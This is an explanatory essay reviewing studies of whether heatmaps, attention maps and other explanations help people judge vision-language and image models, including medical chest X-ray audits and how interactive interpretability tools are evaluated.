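People often look at a heatmap to help them decide whether to believe a model's answer. To test whether it helps, researchers show people an image, a question and an explanation, and ask them to predict whether the model will answer correctly or what it will answer. Another group does the same task without the explanation. If the explanation is informative about the model, the group that sees it should predict more accurately.

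Asking people which explanation they prefer does not test whether it helps them judge a model. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians compared attention maps from two versions of a model on 20 medical images, without knowing which version produced each map. They chose the map that looked more "clinically reasonable and trustworthy". Their choices show which maps fit clinical expectations, but not whether the maps would help a clinician notice a wrong answer.

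When people predict whether a model will answer correctly, their accuracy needs a baseline. If the model answers 70% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the model. Reporting the predictions separately for the model's right and wrong answers is therefore useful. People who predict success for 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones can hardly tell them apart.

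### Feedback helped, heatmaps did not

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test on a question-answering model. The model dated from 2016 and chose among 1,000 possible answers. The team recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

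Some participants received feedback after every practice image. Some also saw an explanation, which was an attention map, a Grad-CAM heatmap or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden.

| | Right or wrong? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing success, or the question's most common answer | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
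| People with feedback during practice | 75.8% | 51.1% |

None of the three explanations made a significant difference, whether people saw them with feedback, without feedback or only during practice. Feedback helped because the model's answers followed patterns that people could learn but that a heatmap of one image does not reveal. For example, the model often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

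The Grad-CAM heatmaps did contain some useful information. A small network given the question and the heatmap predicted the model's success with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for a similar network given the question and ordinary image features. But the networks learned from a large share of the dataset, while people had 50 practice images. Giving each person a single question also made the model's behavior unusually easy to learn, so feedback might help less with varied questions. A nonsignificant result also does not rule out a small benefit from the explanations.

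### Sensible maps for wrong answers

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) found that attention maps fail to help partly because they match human attention about equally well whether the model is right or wrong. The average rank correlation between the model's maps and records of where people looked to answer the same questions was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Yet people tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant object. For the question "What kind of truck is this?", the map highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" for a dump truck.

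To address this, Ray and colleagues added error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the first would fail, then used Grad-CAM to find the parts of the image that raised the predicted chance of failure. If an error map covers the truck, the user can see that the model may have attended to the right object but misidentified it.

In a test of the maps, four separate groups of users predicted whether the model would be right. One group saw error maps with attention from the head whose maps best separated right answers from wrong ones. Another saw error maps with attention maps from a network trained to imitate human attention.

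| What users saw | All predictions correct | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Best head and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Imitated human attention and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

The paper's summary describes an expected improvement of 30%, but the table shows about three percentage points. Even if all the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last group's gain over the first would be about 0.7 to 5.2 points. The true interval is wider because five people rated each image-question pair.

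The best head and error maps helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Without maps, people expected the model to be right for 64% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. With these maps, the figures were 60% and 40%. Part of the improvement on wrong answers came from greater suspicion overall, since people also doubted more of the right answers.

The second network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, better than people did with any of the maps. Telling people its prediction might therefore have helped more than drawing a map of it. Ray and colleagues also devised a fake attention map that highlighted the centre of the image when the second network expected success and a random place when it expected failure. On their automatic measure of helpfulness, the fake map scored 14.5 and the best genuine combination scored 7.7. They did not show the fake map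 to users. It closely resembles the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, whose explanations help people although they are false.

### Good, bad and random maps

Two other experiments used image-only models. They are indirect evidence about VLMs, but their designs isolate the effect of the explanation more cleanly.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Everyone who had the model's help saw predictions from the same model, so only the explanation varied. One group saw genuine heatmaps, computed from the model's gradients. A second saw heatmaps from a different model, which had learned to use background brightness as a clue to age. A third saw random blobs near the edge of the photograph.

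| Help from the model | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and genuine heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and misleading heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but none of the heatmaps significantly changed their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, gave the same average error as the genuine heatmap. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect, such as the 0.7 years between the genuine and random heatmaps. The trial does show that people can rate a meaningless explanation above the middle of the scale. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at finding faces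 but followed its predictions anyway, because the ages sounded mostly right.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods for image classifiers on 950 people, in 19 studies of 50 each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When the explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird images, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

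In the other task, people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and had to choose the heatmap for the correct species. Kim and colleagues left out the species' names so that people had to rely on the heatmaps rather than their knowledge of birds. People chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the model was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly in 26.4% of cases, about the same as guessing, so the heatmaps gave them almost no help in correcting the model's mistakes.

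Kim and colleagues also compared these results with three automatic scores for how well a heatmap locates the object. The scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence and no clear relation to their choices. A heatmap that covers the bird well is therefore not necessarily more useful than one that doesn't. They did not make the same comparison for deletion tests.

The participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they saw their own scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

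### An explanation that people can check

A more recent evaluation of a different kind of explanation had better results. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presented CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about document pages. The model predicts a heatmap of the regions relevant to the question, then a box around the answer's likely location. It crops the page to that box and reads the answer from the crop alone. The box therefore shows which part of the page the answer came from, whereas a heatmap added afterwards may not show the regions the model used.

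Seventeen people, 11 of them students, each looked at 12 examples. In the first six, they saw the page, the question, the explanations and the model's answer. They judged 88% of the model's right answers and only 9% of its wrong answers to be right. In the other six, they had to work out the answer from the page and the explanations. They found the correct answer in 88% of cases where the model had been right, but in only 15% where it had been wrong.

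These figures do not show how much the explanations helped, because the evaluation had no comparison group that went without them. Someone who sees a letter and the question "What is the name of the University?" can find the answer in the letterhead without an explanation. Each half of the evaluation included only two wrong answers, so the results may depend on those pages. The examples also made the model look more reliable than it is, since two-thirds of the answers people saw were right, while the main version of CoExVQA answers 34% of questions correctly on one dataset and 61% on another.

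The participants found the box more useful than the heatmap. When the answer was right, they rated the box 6.2 out of 7 on average and the heatmap 4.4. They also tended to agree that the heatmap sometimes looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant regions.

Some of CoExVQA's mistakes show how the box can help. When asked for the total of a bill, the model answered "$1,000.00", but its box contained no readable text. In another case, the box was in the right place, but the model misread 10,596 as 10,646. A user who reads what is in the box can catch both errors. The box is less helpful if it surrounds plausible but wrong text. When asked for a company's name, the model boxed a cigarette brand, but the company's name was at the top of the page. To notice this, the user has to look at the rest of the page.

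### The chest X-ray audit

A heatmap could help radiologists decide whether to trust a model's finding on an individual image. In 2026, a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four VLMs on thousands of chest X-rays, according to The New Indian Express. They tested the medical models MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5, and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. The team compared the models' heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked, and asked two radiologists to assess the heatmaps.

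MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the marked regions, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that radiologists also look at the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends, so a broader heatmap can be more useful than a tight one. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial radiology model, also argues against overlap scores, on the grounds that a model can attend to the right part of the body without tracing the abnormality's outline. The argument is reasonable, but it also helps a developer defend its own model's heatmaps.

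Overlap can also be high for a heatmap that ignores the particular X-ray. A heatmap that always highlights the heart will do well on patients with an enlarged heart, even if the model based its diagnosis on something else. The Russian news article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) reports that, in typical cases, the four models' attention was no more accurate than simple templates based on where each disease usually appears. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the disease based on the particular X-ray, but only in unusual cases.

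Experts' ratings can have the same weakness, because a heatmap in the usual place looks sensible. The audit's radiologists read 124 cases, but the published accounts do not report whether the heatmaps made their diagnoses more accurate. The radiologists' higher ratings for MedGemma therefore do not show that its heatmaps are more useful in practice. In a test on 637 X-rays, *Attention Without Grounding* found that MedGemma's attention covered radiologists' boxes less (0.037) than it covered shifted, distant or randomly sized boxes (0.042 to 0.052). The two studies used different data, so they do not contradict each other, but good ratings are not enough to establish that a model attends to the disease.

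Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. When the team removed diagnostic information, the models located disease less accurately. If Faizan is right, a heatmap in the expected place partly restates the diagnosis, so a radiologist should not count it as independent evidence.

*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) shows that ratings of a model's heatmaps can be a poor guide to the quality of its decisions. Experts graded 116 heatmaps from a model that ranks chest X-rays by urgency and found 54.3% clinically acceptable. Another 26.7% failed completely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices instead of the disease. But in a separate check of 100 X-rays, the model's urgency levels agreed with a radiologist's only slightly better than chance (weighted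 kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance).

Radiologists might use a simpler rule and distrust any finding whose heatmap peaks in the wrong place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) provides some evidence against this rule from image-only classifiers. On X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the marked region for only 15.1% of the findings that one of the two classifiers had correctly flagged. A radiologist following the rule would have rejected the other 85% or so. For the second classifier, the peak was inside the region for 68.7% of correct findings, so the radiologist would have rejected fewer than a third.

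A method can also match radiologists' expectations better while reflecting the model less faithfully. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), which mainly studied image-only classifiers, tested a heatmap method called PACE. By a loose standard of overlap, PACE agreed better with radiologists than the alternatives did, but less well with the classifier in all three network designs. Anyone who preferred PACE's heatmaps would therefore be choosing the less faithful explanation.

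### How researchers evaluate interactive tools

Interactive tools are harder to test than single heatmaps because users choose what to look at and may be looking for different things. Researchers mostly evaluate these tools through case studies, expert interviews and small user studies.

In a case study, someone uses a tool on a real model and describes what they found. Aflalo and colleagues presented VL-InterpreT this way, as Stan and colleagues did LVLM-Interpret. A case study can show that a tool makes some pattern visible, such as a head that links words to the matching patches, but not how often users find such patterns, because the researchers choose which examples to publish. The user is also often one of the tool's developers, who knows where to click and what a promising pattern looks like. Case studies are more convincing when the researchers check what they found, as Stan and colleagues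 did by recolouring the shirt.

Interviews show whether a tool fits the way people work and what they distrust or misunderstand. The expert who asked Yeh and colleagues how to know whether to trust AttentionViz's plots raised a problem that measuring speed would not have revealed. But praise in an interview is weak evidence that a tool works, because people may be polite to the developer. Even without that pressure, participants in Chu and colleagues' experiment gave fairly good ratings to random heatmaps.

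A user study can compare a tool with what people would otherwise use, as the Embedding Comparator's study did with a programming notebook. That study had 15 participants. A group that size can reveal large differences in speed, but it gives only rough estimates of how often people succeed. If 10 of 15 people find a fault in a model, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 38% to 88%.

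Evaluators also need to check whether users' insights are correct, since a tool that helps people reach wrong conclusions faster would do well on a count of insights. One way to check is to give users a model with a known fault. Chu and colleagues created such a model by making background brightness a clue to age. They used it to produce misleading heatmaps, but the same kind of model could test whether a tool helps users discover that the model relies on the background.

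Kim and colleagues say that the time and expertise needed to design a study are a greater obstacle than money. They paid $70 for a study of Grad-CAM with 50 participants. However, their participants spent about seven minutes on a task that required no training. A study of VLM-Lens or AttentionViz would need hours from people who understand hidden states and attention heads.

### Forming hypotheses instead of judging answers

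Developers of interactive tools can object that most of these experiments test the wrong use. An expert who studies a VLM may want to find patterns worth investigating rather than decide whether a particular answer is right, and a tool can be useful for this even if many of the patterns turn out to be false. A researcher who follows a false lead loses a few hours, which is much less serious than the harm a patient may suffer if a radiologist trusts a misleading heatmap.

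The work on gaze heads supports this view, since Gandikota and Bau used attention weights to choose where to intervene, and the intervention provided the evidence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' results also fit, since people learned to predict the model's behaviour by seeing how it behaved on many images. Tools that display hundreds of inputs together may help experts find patterns in a model's behaviour, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not test this.

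But experts can also easily read false patterns into explanations, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues found when they tried their own prediction tasks. An interactive tool may increase this risk, because someone who can browse 1,024 attention maps for a single word will probably find one that fits almost any theory.

The objection therefore holds only if users test their hypotheses. It also doesn't apply to heatmaps in products for radiologists or office workers, who have to judge single answers and usually can't run experiments on the model.

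A fair test of a tool for experts would measure the quality of their hypotheses. For example, researchers could train a VLM to give the colour of the wall when asked about the colour of a shirt in front of it, then ask 40 experts to find the fault. Half would use the tool, and half would use a code notebook with the same access to the model. The researchers would count how many people in each group identified the wall as the source of the error, how long they took and how many false explanations they proposed. They would also need to include a model without the fault, to see how often the tool leads experts to report a problem that doesn't exist.
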